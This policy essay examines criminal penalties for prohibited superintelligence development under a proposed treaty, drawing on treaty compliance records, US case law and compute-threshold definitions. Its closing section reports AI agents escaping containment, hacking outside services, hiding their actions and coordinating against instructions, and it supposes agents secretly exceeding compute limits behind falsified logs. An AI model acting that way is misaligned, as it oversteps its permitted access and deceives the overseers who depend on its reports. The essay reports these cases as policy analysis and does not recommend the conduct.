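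In practice, each person's decision to refuse would affect others' decisions. One respected researcher who resigned over the law might lead half the team to resign too, or a confident chief executive might persuade everyone to stay. The company could also hire replacements from outside. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000. Most attendees couldn't lead a frontier project, but some could replace team members who left.

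The argument is weakest for projects only slightly above the treaty's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the executive's run at 3 × 10²⁴. A company wouldn't need the world's best 150 researchers to repeat what a competitor had already done and described in public, but it might well need them to invent the methods that lead from today's models to ASI. Refusals would therefore probably do more to slow that work than to prevent every violation.

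Headcounts will also become a worse guide as AI does more of the work. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies already say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code, and they warn that automated AI research could speed up progress sharply. A project that once needed 100 engineers might then need ten, leaving fewer people whom the threat of prison could deter.

### People whom prison might not deter

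Some developers believe that a rival will build ASI if they don't. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues. Someone who believes this may see refusing to take part as pointless, and may even think that breaking the law is responsible if she trusts her own company more than its competitors. A longer prison sentence does little to change her mind. A treaty that visibly stopped the rivals might, because her reason for taking part depends on what they do. No study in the cartel or fraud literature tests this, since price-fixers don't usually believe that they are preventing greater harm by their competitors.

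Other developers may be drawn by the potential reward. Scher and colleagues write that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its maker wants, could give its maker unrivalled economic and military power, and that between one and ten people might control it. Someone who expects to be one of those people might accept even the risk of life imprisonment. Most of the project's staff would not share that control. They would receive salaries and perhaps shares, and would face much the same prison term if the law covered them, so the threat would probably deter them more than it would deter the founder.

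A violator might also expect success to put her beyond punishment. If she ends up controlling the most powerful technology in the world, no prosecutor may be able to charge her. If the system escapes everyone's control and causes a catastrophe, there may be no courts left to try her. So only the chance of being caught before she finishes deters her. If she has a 50% chance of being convicted, but half of that chance would come only after she finishes, she will count only 25%, and a five-year sentence falls from 2.5 expected years to 1.25. Increasing the sentence for a completed ASI would therefore add almost no deterrence, but legislators can punish attempts, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, and inspectors can monitor chips and electricity during a training run.

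Someone facing prison for prohibited AI work might move abroad instead of stopping. U4 notes that cartel members can break the law in one country and flee to a more lenient one, so the deterrent value of a country's prison sentences depends partly on the laws elsewhere. A large AI project is harder to move than a price-fixing agreement because it needs chips, buildings and power. But the company could rent computing capacity abroad, and its researchers could take their knowledge with them. Unless other countries close these havens, a harsh national law might mainly change where the work happens.

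### Executives, researchers or the company?

The executive in the earlier example is the obvious person to deter. She chose to order the run and has the power to stop it, and her company probably couldn't have paid for the computation without her approval. Deterring her would prevent the violation without anyone having to persuade 20 engineers. But her position also makes it easier for her to avoid leaving written evidence, for instance by asking her staff to "meet the schedule" without mentioning the threshold.

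The researcher knows more than the executive about what the company did. He can read the logs and calculate the number of operations, and he put the false figure in the declaration. He is also easier to blame. If investigators find the discrepancy, his superiors can call him a rogue employee and point to a company policy that forbids lying. He deserves punishment if he knowingly filed a false report, but if he goes to prison while the executive keeps her job, other executives will learn to have a subordinate take the blame.

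Researchers may still be easier to deter than executives. A treaty like the one MIRI proposed would leave them lawful jobs running existing models or building narrow medical and scientific systems, so refusing a prohibited project needn't end their careers. An executive who has promised investors ASI has fewer alternatives.

The company remains a useful target alongside executives and researchers. It owns the chips, holds the records and may keep the project going after one executive leaves. A state that prosecuted only individuals could leave the company free to hire new ones and try again. Simpson and colleagues found hints that sanctions against corporations work better than sanctions against individuals for financial crimes, although they had few studies to go on. They also suggested that individuals might sometimes respond more readily than companies, because a manager who knows a regulator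 personally may care about losing that regulator's trust, while a large organization carries on as before.

To convict executives, prosecutors need a way to hold them responsible even when a subordinate can be blamed. American law offers one in the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *United States v. Park* in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about the conditions there. He consulted the company's legal department, which told him that the manager in charge was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty to violating the federal food and drug law, and a jury convicted Park too.

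The Court upheld Park's conviction. The government had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he took part in the violation or intended it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it, but delegating the task to a subordinate wasn't a sufficient defense.

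A similar rule for AI could cover an executive who signed a training budget without asking how much computation it would buy. It would give her a reason to ask and to check the answer before anyone filed a declaration. It would do little to deter researchers without authority over the training run or the declaration. The rule might also discourage capable people from taking responsibility for compliance, since they could be prosecuted for other people's mistakes.

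The main limit on copying *Park* is that the penalties involved were light. Park was fined $250, and a first offence without intent to defraud under the same food and drug law is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Courts have occasionally imposed prison terms under that law. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not admitted to knowing that their eggs were contaminated. But in *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require proof of what a gun owner knew about his weapon, even though the statute didn't mention knowledge. An AI statute that combined the *Park* standard with the Sanders–Casar maximum of twenty years would face strong resistance in American courts, and a state that wanted long sentences for executives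 would probably have to prove what they knew.

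## Would a duty to criminalize make the treaty more credible?

A duty to criminalize could give governments more reason to trust each other, even if the threat of prison deterred few executives. A country that stops training large models gives up money and perhaps military power, so it will want evidence that its rivals have stopped too.

A duty to criminalize might make the treaty more credible in four ways. Passing a criminal law takes parliamentary time and annoys a powerful industry, so a government that does it may be showing that it means to comply. The law also stays in force under later governments unless they repeal it. Prosecutions are public, so other states can see them. And if every member makes the same conduct a crime, developers have fewer countries to move to.

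An honest government would probably try to stop prohibited training whether or not the treaty required it to pass a criminal law. A harder test of this requirement is what a government would do if it signed the treaty while planning to let its own companies continue the training.

### What a government planning to cheat would do

A government that planned to cheat would probably still pass the law. The statute would do little to constrain a government that controls its own prosecutors, and failing to pass it would attract suspicion. Suppose other members believe that 80% of governments are honest, and expect 90% of honest governments and 70% of cheating ones to pass the law on time. When a government does so, they should raise their estimate that it is honest from 80% to about 84%, which is hardly enough to justify a treaty clause. If they expected only 20% of cheating governments to pass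 it on time, the estimate would rise to about 95%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that passing the law is informative only if cheating governments are much less willing to do it than honest ones. This is most likely in countries with independent prosecutors and judges, who might use the law against the people the government wants to protect. But these countries also tend to have a free press and an opposition, which give rivals other ways to learn about a secret project. The law would reveal least about closed governments, which other members would most want to know about.

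The law's effect on later governments is more promising. In practice, American presidents can leave a treaty on their own, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they can't repeal a statute without Congress. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, a company executive who ordered a prohibited training run would still be committing a crime, unless Congress had written the statute to lapse with the treaty.

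A later government that wanted to cheat could leave the law in place and stop enforcing it. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 law that makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. He argued that enforcement put those companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Congress hadn't changed the law. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. A president who thought the US was losing an AI race to China could make much the same argument for not enforcing a ban on large training runs.

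Even so, the statute kept some of its force during the pause. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a foreign bribery charge, so the next administration could prosecute a bribe that this one ignored. Under a similar AI law, a company's lawyers would have to consider that before telling an executive she was safe from prosecution. The threat of later prosecution may be the most valuable thing a criminal law adds to a treaty, but it works only where power is likely to change hands, and a departing president can pardon people.

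Public prosecutions are harder to interpret. If a country prosecutes nobody, there may have been no violations, or the government may not be looking for them. A cheating government could also put a small start-up on trial, publicize the conviction, and leave its largest company alone. Other states learn more from prosecutions when they already know about a violation. If inspectors report the executive's oversized run and her government hasn't charged anyone a year later, the other members have evidence about its willingness to enforce the law that they couldn't have gotten from its statute.

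Making the same conduct a crime in every member state helps an honest government whose companies try to move abroad. It helps much less if the destination country wants those companies. A cheating government could keep the offence in its criminal code and still welcome a company's executive, engineers and chips. But if the executive's home country asked for her extradition, the host would have to hand her over or openly refuse, and a refusal would be hard to explain if its own law made her conduct a crime.

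### The older argument for acting on persons

In 1787, Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for punishing people instead of states, in essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Under the existing Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers, but it couldn't collect either from individuals, and the states often failed to deliver. In *Federalist No. 15*, Hamilton called making laws for states rather than individuals the "great and radical vice" of that system.

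Hamilton reasoned that a law without a penalty is only advice. A court can impose a penalty on a person, but only an army can impose one on a state, so a union whose laws bind only states must either tolerate disobedience or go to war. He thought treaties had the same weakness. European governments had made many alliances earlier in the eighteenth century, and he concluded from the results that promises backed only by good faith could hardly be relied on.

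*Federalist No. 16* offers an argument against a duty to criminalize. If a union's measures need the help of state legislatures, Hamilton wrote, those legislatures "have only not to act, or to act evasively" to defeat them. If the union's laws apply directly to citizens and its own courts enforce them, a state can block them only by resisting openly, which is riskier. A duty to criminalize reaches individuals only after a national parliament has passed a law and a national prosecutor has chosen to use it, so either can defeat the treaty by doing nothing. Hamilton's argument supports an international court with its own police much better than it supports a clause like Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

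In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewriting the UN Charter to bring about complete disarmament, with UN inspectors and a permanent UN force. Regional UN courts would try individuals who broke the disarmament rules. National parliaments and prosecutors would have no role in these cases, but governments would have to let an outside body arrest and try their citizens, possibly including their officials. No government has accepted such a plan, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting one for AI.

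The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, contained less about individuals. Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted severe, swift and certain penalties for offences that included possessing an atomic bomb, interfering with the international authority, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He worried mainly that a permanent member of the Security Council would veto punishment of its own violations. He noted that the UN could prescribe individual responsibility and punishment on the principles the Allies were then applying at Nuremberg, but he didn't specify a court or say whether states would have to pass criminal laws.

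The Soviet reply was much closer to a duty to criminalize. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and declare any violation a serious crime against humanity. Each party would have six months to pass laws that punished violators severely. The draft did not provide for international inspectors, so each government would have enforced the ban on itself. The Soviet Union was then developing a bomb, which it tested in 1949.

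Moscow proposed a duty to criminalize while it was running a secret weapons programme, and it apparently didn't expect the duty to hinder that programme. This is only one case, and nobody can know how Moscow would have behaved if the convention had come into force.

### How many states pass the laws

Weapons treaties provide the best figures on whether states at least pass the laws they promise. The OPCW counts how many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have legislation covering seven "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no declarable chemical plants. These measures include prohibitions, penalties, and the extension of penal law to nationals abroad. The latest count, which the OPCW (2026) gave its Executive Council in March, is 131 of 193 parties (about 68%). The other rows below come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and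 an earlier OPCW report (2021).

| Date | All initial measures | Some | None, or no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| July 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 |
| March 2026 | 131 | 36 | 26 |

The convention has been in force since 1997, but almost a third of its members still have not reported a complete set of laws. Since 2013, the number with complete laws has grown by about two a year. At that rate, the remaining 62 would need another three decades.

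Even these figures may be too high, because they rely on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally kept the earlier status of the other 57. Some governments said they had no full overview of their own laws, and a few reported less complete legislation than they had reported before. The count may also include countries whose penalties aren't criminal, since the OPCW earlier took the view that penal legislation could involve administrative sanctions.

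Most of the parties that are late to pass legislation don't appear to be trying to cheat. Of the 27 parties without reported legislation in July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they were working on a draft. Some drafts had been stuck for years, and governments complained of too few staff, high turnover and a lack of technical expertise. Governments can move quickly when they get help. The Marshall Islands was not planning to make nerve gas, but it had no law until September 2025. According to the OPCW, it adopted one two months after a delegation that included three members of parliament visited the organization's headquarters to work on the bill.

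Parties have made the least progress on laws covering conduct abroad, which matter most for closing havens. In 2013, 122 parties reported that their penal law fully covered their nationals' acts overseas, and by 2025 only 132 did. Nationals of the other 61 parties might be able to do abroad what they couldn't do at home.

Updating the laws has been slower still. In 2019, after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the convention's members added Novichok agents and some other chemicals to its list of the most tightly controlled substances. The changes took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 of the 193 members that the changes applied in national law, including countries where this happened automatically. Another 12 were working on amendments, and the remaining 99 had either not amended their laws or not reported doing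 so.

An AI treaty would need faster updates. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given result. At that rate, a developer could reach the same result after five years with about 1/243 of the computation. If a country took five years to write a lower compute threshold into its criminal law, the old threshold would by then ban only runs larger than a violator needed.

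None of the seven initial measures concerns whether police or prosecutors have used the law, so a country that has never opened an investigation can score as well as one that investigates every suspicious shipment. These laws also offer little protection when the government itself is the violator. The OPCW has issued four reports identifying Syria's armed forces as the perpetrators of chemical attacks, including attacks carried out after Syria joined the convention in 2013.

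The record on Resolution 1540, which covers private actors, is similar but harder to count. The Security Council's 1540 Committee records each country's measures in a table called a matrix. The Committee's *1540 Matrices* describes a cooperative procedure in which the Committee invites the state to comment, agrees on the contents with it, and publishes the matrix with its consent. This is a reasonable way to find out who needs help but a poor way to expose a government that is hiding something, since the government can object to an embarrassing entry or refuse publication.

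The Committee's 2022 review identified significant progress, according to a later UN statement. In August 2025, its chair told the Security Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to a UN summary of the meeting. The Committee was still trying to approve its programme of work for the period ending in January 2026. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that Council members were still complaining that year about uneven capacities and limited technical assistance, particularly in developing countries.

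### Foreign bribery: a duty that other members check

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, is a better test of enforcement. By 2024, 46 states had joined it. It deals with companies that bribe foreign officials to win business. A home government may be tempted to overlook these bribes because the contracts bring in money and jobs. A government whose companies lead in AI would face a similar and probably stronger temptation.

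The convention largely avoids the ambiguity in the chemical treaty. Article 1 requires each party to make foreign bribery "a criminal offence". Article 3 requires that individuals can be imprisoned, for terms long enough to allow extradition and legal assistance. Under Article 5, national economic interest and relations with other states must not influence investigations or prosecutions.

Members also check on each other. Examiners from two other countries visit, question officials and prosecutors, and hear from companies and campaign groups. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery then discusses and publishes a report. The country under review can dispute the findings but can't block the report, which is very different from the 1540 matrices. The earliest reviews assessed whether members had passed adequate laws, and later ones increasingly examined cases.

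The members did pass laws, but many hardly used them. OECD figures up to the end of 2018 show criminal sanctions against more than 600 people and about 200 companies, but nearly half the members had never punished anyone for foreign bribery. Japan had brought only five cases in the two decades after its law took effect. Japan has many capable prosecutors, so its record can't be explained by a lack of legal capacity, the usual explanation for missing chemical weapons laws.

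Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, rates countries by their investigations, charges and convictions, adjusted for their share of world exports. Its *Exporting Corruption* reports classed seven countries as active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and two in 2022, the United States and Switzerland. The 2022 report covered 43 of the convention's members, so about 5% of them were actively enforcing laws against a crime that all had promised to punish. That count predates 2025, when the United States, the convention's most active enforcer, paused new cases for reasons that are hard to reconcile with Article 5.

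Japan's five cases in twenty years more likely reflect weak enforcement than honest companies, because Japan is a major exporter to countries where bribery is common. As with cartels, though, few cases could also mean few crimes.

### What peer review can add

In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into whether BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials over arms contracts, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. The company denied the bribery. Britain's highest court later ruled that dropping the investigation was lawful, and the convention and its review process couldn't force Britain to reopen it.

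The Working Group did put pressure on Britain over the decision. In 2008 it published a severe report on Britain's outdated bribery laws, warning that if the government didn't replace them, business partners and development banks might have to make extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. British reformers had wanted a new law for years, so the review wasn't the only reason it passed, but it gave foreign companies and banks a reason to care whether Britain changed its laws. The United States, another member, also acted against BAE after the company's own government had stopped. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty there to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million fine.

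Reviews seem to be better at producing laws than prosecutions. Japan responded to criticism by raising the maximum prison sentence for foreign bribery from five years to ten, effective in 2024. But a longer sentence matters little if prosecutors rarely bring charges. Despite its new law, Britain dropped out of Transparency International's group of active enforcers in 2022.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews changed what companies did. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) used surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Executives rarely admit to bribery, so the surveys gave them a list of activities and asked only how many their company had engaged in. A random group received a list that also included bribery. If that group averaged 1.8 activities and the others 1.6, for example, about 20% of companies had paid bribes, although nobody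 could tell which ones.

Jensen and Malesky found that companies from the convention's member countries became less likely to bribe after the OECD began a tougher round of reviews in 2010. Most of those countries had passed their anti-bribery laws about a decade earlier. The surveys started too late to measure the effect of the laws themselves, but the result suggests that the laws deterred less bribery than they could have until other members started asking about enforcement.

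### Where the bribery went

The gain was smaller than it looked. Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Wolford (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, found that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more in Vietnam after the tougher reviews began. They were competing with companies from member countries for the same permits and contracts, and a bribe could buy them a bigger advantage once those competitors had become more cautious.

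Wider membership may make each member's law work better. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977 and spent two decades asking other countries to do the same, partly because American companies complained of losing contracts. Cuervo-Cazurra (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Laws against Bribery Abroad*, found signs in foreign investment data that American investors became warier of corrupt countries only after other countries had adopted similar laws under the OECD convention. Investment is an indirect measure of bribery, since a company can avoid a corrupt country for other reasons or invest there without paying bribes.

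Leakage could be worse for AI than for bribery. When a company outside the bribery convention wins a contract corruptly, an honest competitor loses some business. If companies in member states stop pursuing ASI, a company outside the treaty has a better chance of building it first, which may attract investors and researchers. A treaty that covered most of the world's developers could therefore make the remaining ones more ambitious.

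Treaty members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. That would do more than a criminal law to keep prohibited development from moving to those countries, though a law would help against an engineer who took only her knowledge abroad.

### Whose laws would matter for AI?

Counting the countries that lack a law is a misleading way to judge how much the missing laws matter. The Marshall Islands and the United States each count as one of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. At first, an AI treaty would depend mainly on the few countries that have large clusters of chips or make the equipment used to produce chips. These governments have enough lawyers to write a statute within a year. If one of them still hadn't passed it after three years, other members would have good reason to be suspicious.

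The same governments would have the most to gain from leaving their laws unused, and the bribery record shows that a rich country with capable prosecutors can keep a good law for twenty years and barely apply it. Negotiators who want the duty to change behaviour would need reviewers to examine what happened after each suspected violation, including who investigated it and why they stopped. Without such reviews, most governments would probably pass a law and do nothing more.

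Reviewers would also need to work much faster than they have on bribery. Britain replaced its bribery laws eleven years after the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention came into force, whereas a prohibited training run might take three months. To learn of the run in time to stop it, other members would need inspectors in the data centre, because a review of the country's prosecutors would come too late.

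## Can the crime be defined precisely enough?

Before a prosecutor can charge the executive, her country's legislature must define the crime. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, prohibits retroactive punishment, and governments may not suspend that rule even in an emergency. The United States has ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, though its own criminal code has contained the same principle since 1997.

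The law must also be clear enough to obey. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies an almost identical rule, asks whether people could have worked out from the text, with a lawyer's help if necessary, that their conduct was criminal. It is stricter with professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that French law defined "medicinal product" too loosely for him to know that he couldn't sell vitamin C and antiseptics. The court thought proper legal advice would have warned him of the risk. An AI executive with a legal department would probably fare no better.

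American courts can strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to choose their targets. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that apply a risk standard to a defendant's actual conduct. It has also tolerated looser wording in business regulation, where companies can consult lawyers and regulators, than in laws that restrict speech.

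### Capability

The most direct definition would cover what the treaty's supporters fear, a machine that outthinks people. Sanders and Casar's bill summary of 3 September 2026 defined artificial superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, set a higher bar, AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The bill itself refers to most domains or tasks, according to Stan.

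Removing "match" was probably the more important change. Superintelligence is usually distinguished from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only equal human reasoning, as Roll Call explains. The first wording banned both. The two standards were already easy to mix up. MeriTalk's report on the 3 September announcement first described a ban on AI that would "surpass human intelligence" and then quoted the summary's "match or exceed".

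Some current systems may already meet the first wording. Leading models in 2026 can translate between dozens of languages, write software and solve mathematics problems that most adults cannot, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. The defence would reply that the model does worse than a good literary translator or an experienced engineer. Neither wording specifies whether the model should be compared with an average adult or an expert, and the answer could decide whether a company's staff have committed a crime.

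"Most domains" is stricter, but it requires a list of domains to count. Suppose the prosecution tests a model on 40 tasks and it beats professionals on 22 of them (55%). If the defence adds ten tasks that the model fails, the share it wins falls to 44%, although the model has not changed. A legislature could name the tests in advance, but they would soon be out of date, and developers might train models to score just below the limit.

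Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, and Scher and colleagues' treaty text defines ASI solely by a test of this kind, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so a jury would have to choose between experts' predictions about an event that has never happened, which is uncomfortably close to the guesswork in *Johnson*. The 3 September summary added "undermining the U.S. government", a phrase that an ambitious prosecutor might apply to a model that writes good propaganda. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

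The deeper problem is timing. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. Whether an executive committed a crime by approving a run would therefore depend on capabilities that emerge months later. The phrase "can easily be modified" makes her position worse, because she would also have to foresee what other people might add to the model.

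A legislature could require proof that a developer knew what the model would become, but this would protect the wrong people. A developer who sincerely believed that today's methods can never produce superintelligence would have a defence, while one who had written a memo worrying about the danger could have it used against him. It makes more sense to use capability to decide what a company may do with a finished model. If agreed tests show a dangerous ability, the staff know about it, and the law can punish them for deploying the model anyway. But that is too late for supporters of a treaty meant to stop such a model from existing.

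### Computation

MIRI's draft sets numerical limits instead. A training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and one above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Further training of a model that predates the agreement or has already finished its main training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lowest limit. At that speed, the chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

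Developers can estimate a training run's size in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10²³, which is legal with approval. If the team keeps adding data, the same model crosses the limit at about 20.8 trillion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the original 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and is illegal from the start. The executive can do this calculation before signing the budget, and a prosecutor can repeat it for the jury.

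The rule is only an approximation, and its result depends on using the right parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller figure gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. The larger one gives about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times as much. The draft avoids another dispute by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a company can't halve its total by using less precise arithmetic.

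Other details of the definition also matter when a violation can lead to prison. Suppose the team training the 8-billion-parameter model abandons two attempts after hardware failures, each having used 20% of the planned computation. If those attempts count, the total is 1.008 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run exceeds the legal limit by less than 1%. The draft's definition of a training run leaves unclear whether abandoned attempts count.

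The two published versions of MIRI's draft also differ on what counts as permission. Under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a company may start a monitored run if the treaty body hasn't replied within 30 days or asked for more time. Scher and colleagues' version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A company that began training after a month without a reply would be acting legally under the first version but illegally under the second. A legislature can fix all of this with a few paragraphs of definitions, but a similar fix would not make "most domains" precise enough.

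### What a clear limit misses

Clear limits can still miss dangerous work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If someone made another discovery of that size, the legal run of 7.2 × 10²³ could produce a model that would previously have needed about 5.2 × 10²⁴, five times the limit. The treaty would then have failed to prevent such a model even though the executive obeyed the law.

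A company could also divide a large run into smaller ones. If it trained a model in 112 stages of 9 × 10²¹, each stage would be too small to report, but together they would exceed 10²⁴. A court would probably treat the stages as a single run. But the executive's lawyers would argue that each stage was a complete computational process, and American courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

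People have used the same trick to avoid bank reporting rules. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each, because larger cash payments triggered a report to the government. Splitting payments for that purpose was already a crime, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't been required to find that he knew it was illegal. Later that year, Congress changed the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this. An AI statute could likewise count related runs together and punish anyone who splits them to avoid a limit, even if they don't know that splitting is illegal.

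Existing models are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them. The lower limit on later training would stop large modifications, but a user can get better results by writing better prompts, connecting the model to other software or letting it reason for longer. These methods don't count as training because they don't change the model's parameters.

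### Research

A ban on research has no equivalent of the FLOP count, and the two versions of MIRI's Article VIII show how hard it is to find one. The *If Anyone Builds It* version restricts far more than the version by Scher and colleagues.

| Research | Website text | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train frontier models | Any that improve capability or efficiency | Those that "significantly" raise capability towards ASI or "dramatically" cut computation |
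| Training spread across many sites | All of it, plus methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI outside monitored facilities or that aim to evade the limits |
| AI that doesn't use machine learning | All of it | Only if it would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Better manufacturing and more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in the article | Permitted if it doesn't advance general capabilities |

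The website text is clearer but covers too much. A student who made a standard training method 2% faster would be doing restricted research. So would a programmer who tried a new way to write a chess program from hand-made rules, since that is AI without machine learning. The narrower text would exclude both, but only by using terms that nobody can measure. If a researcher finds a way to cut a run's computation by 30%, a jury might not call that dramatic. Ten such cuts in succession would leave less than 3% of the original computation.

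A researcher also has to predict what an experiment will show before he runs it. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and one that looked minor can turn out to matter. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. A fair law would make him criminally liable only if he understood what he had found and then carried on or hid it. American judges would probably examine the ban on publishing and teaching even more closely, because it restricts speech.

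### When the treaty body moves the line

Both texts let an international division change the research categories, including the boundary between controlled and prohibited research. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's director-general can also change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, fundamental changes need a formal amendment, but the technical body can update most definitions unless the Council vetoes the change.

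These powers make sense for a treaty about a fast-moving technology, but they fit badly with prison sentences. Suppose the executive starts the legal 7.2 × 10²³ run, which will take 90 days. On day 40, when the run has used 3.2 × 10²³, the director-general lowers the limit to 3 × 10²³. The executive can't be guilty of what the company did before the change, but she may be committing a crime from that day if the run continues. If the Council then lets the change lapse, a prosecutor would have to explain why she should go to prison for something that was illegal for only 30 days.

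National criminal law has already dealt with lists of banned items that change over time. American drug law lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new substance, and people can go to prison for making it. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), a case about a designer drug called Euphoria. Congress had set the conditions for a temporary ban, and the attorney general had to publish a notice at least 30 days before imposing one.

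Unlike an American official, however, the director-general of a treaty body doesn't answer to the president or to American courts. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled on decisions about a pesticide that the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had made after the United States joined. It held that the decisions weren't law that American judges could enforce, partly because giving an international body the power to make such law would raise constitutional problems. The case involved no criminal charge, and a court would presumably be more cautious if one did.

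The usual solution is for each country to adopt the change itself. When a UN commission adds a drug to the lists in the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, members generally have 180 days to apply the controls. In that time, a developer could finish two 90-day training runs. An AI treaty could require a company to stop at once under its licence, with the criminal penalty applying once the national list changed.

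### What the accused knew, and what her software did

A law might require proof that an executive knew the size of a training run. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, so an executive who told her staff never to put the FLOP count in an email would have trouble claiming ignorance.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the crime harder to define because they could start a training run that nobody ordered. An agent could do this without being able to replace a whole research team. The bill's sponsors may be exaggerating when they say current models can automate research, and forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033.

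AI agents have already gone well beyond their instructions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had also got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the real systems of three organizations during tests.

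None of these incidents was a prohibited training run, but one could start in a similar way. Suppose the executive gives a group of agents a computing account and tells them to improve the company's model by the end of the month. They rent extra chips through several suppliers and train for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the log the researcher checks each morning shows half that. No court can convict the agents. If the executive planned this, the law could treat the agents as her tools, as it treats a small child whom a burglar sends through a window. If she didn't, neither she nor the researcher knowingly trained anything above the limit.

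Recklessness would cover some of these cases. If she knew that the agents could rent chips and ignored a warning about it, a jury could find that she took a serious risk. It would be simpler to make her responsible for something she controls, such as a hard cap on how much computation agents can buy. Britain's Bribery Act already takes this approach with companies. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Extending that approach to individuals would mean punishing some people for poor supervision, and a long prison term for that is hard to justify.

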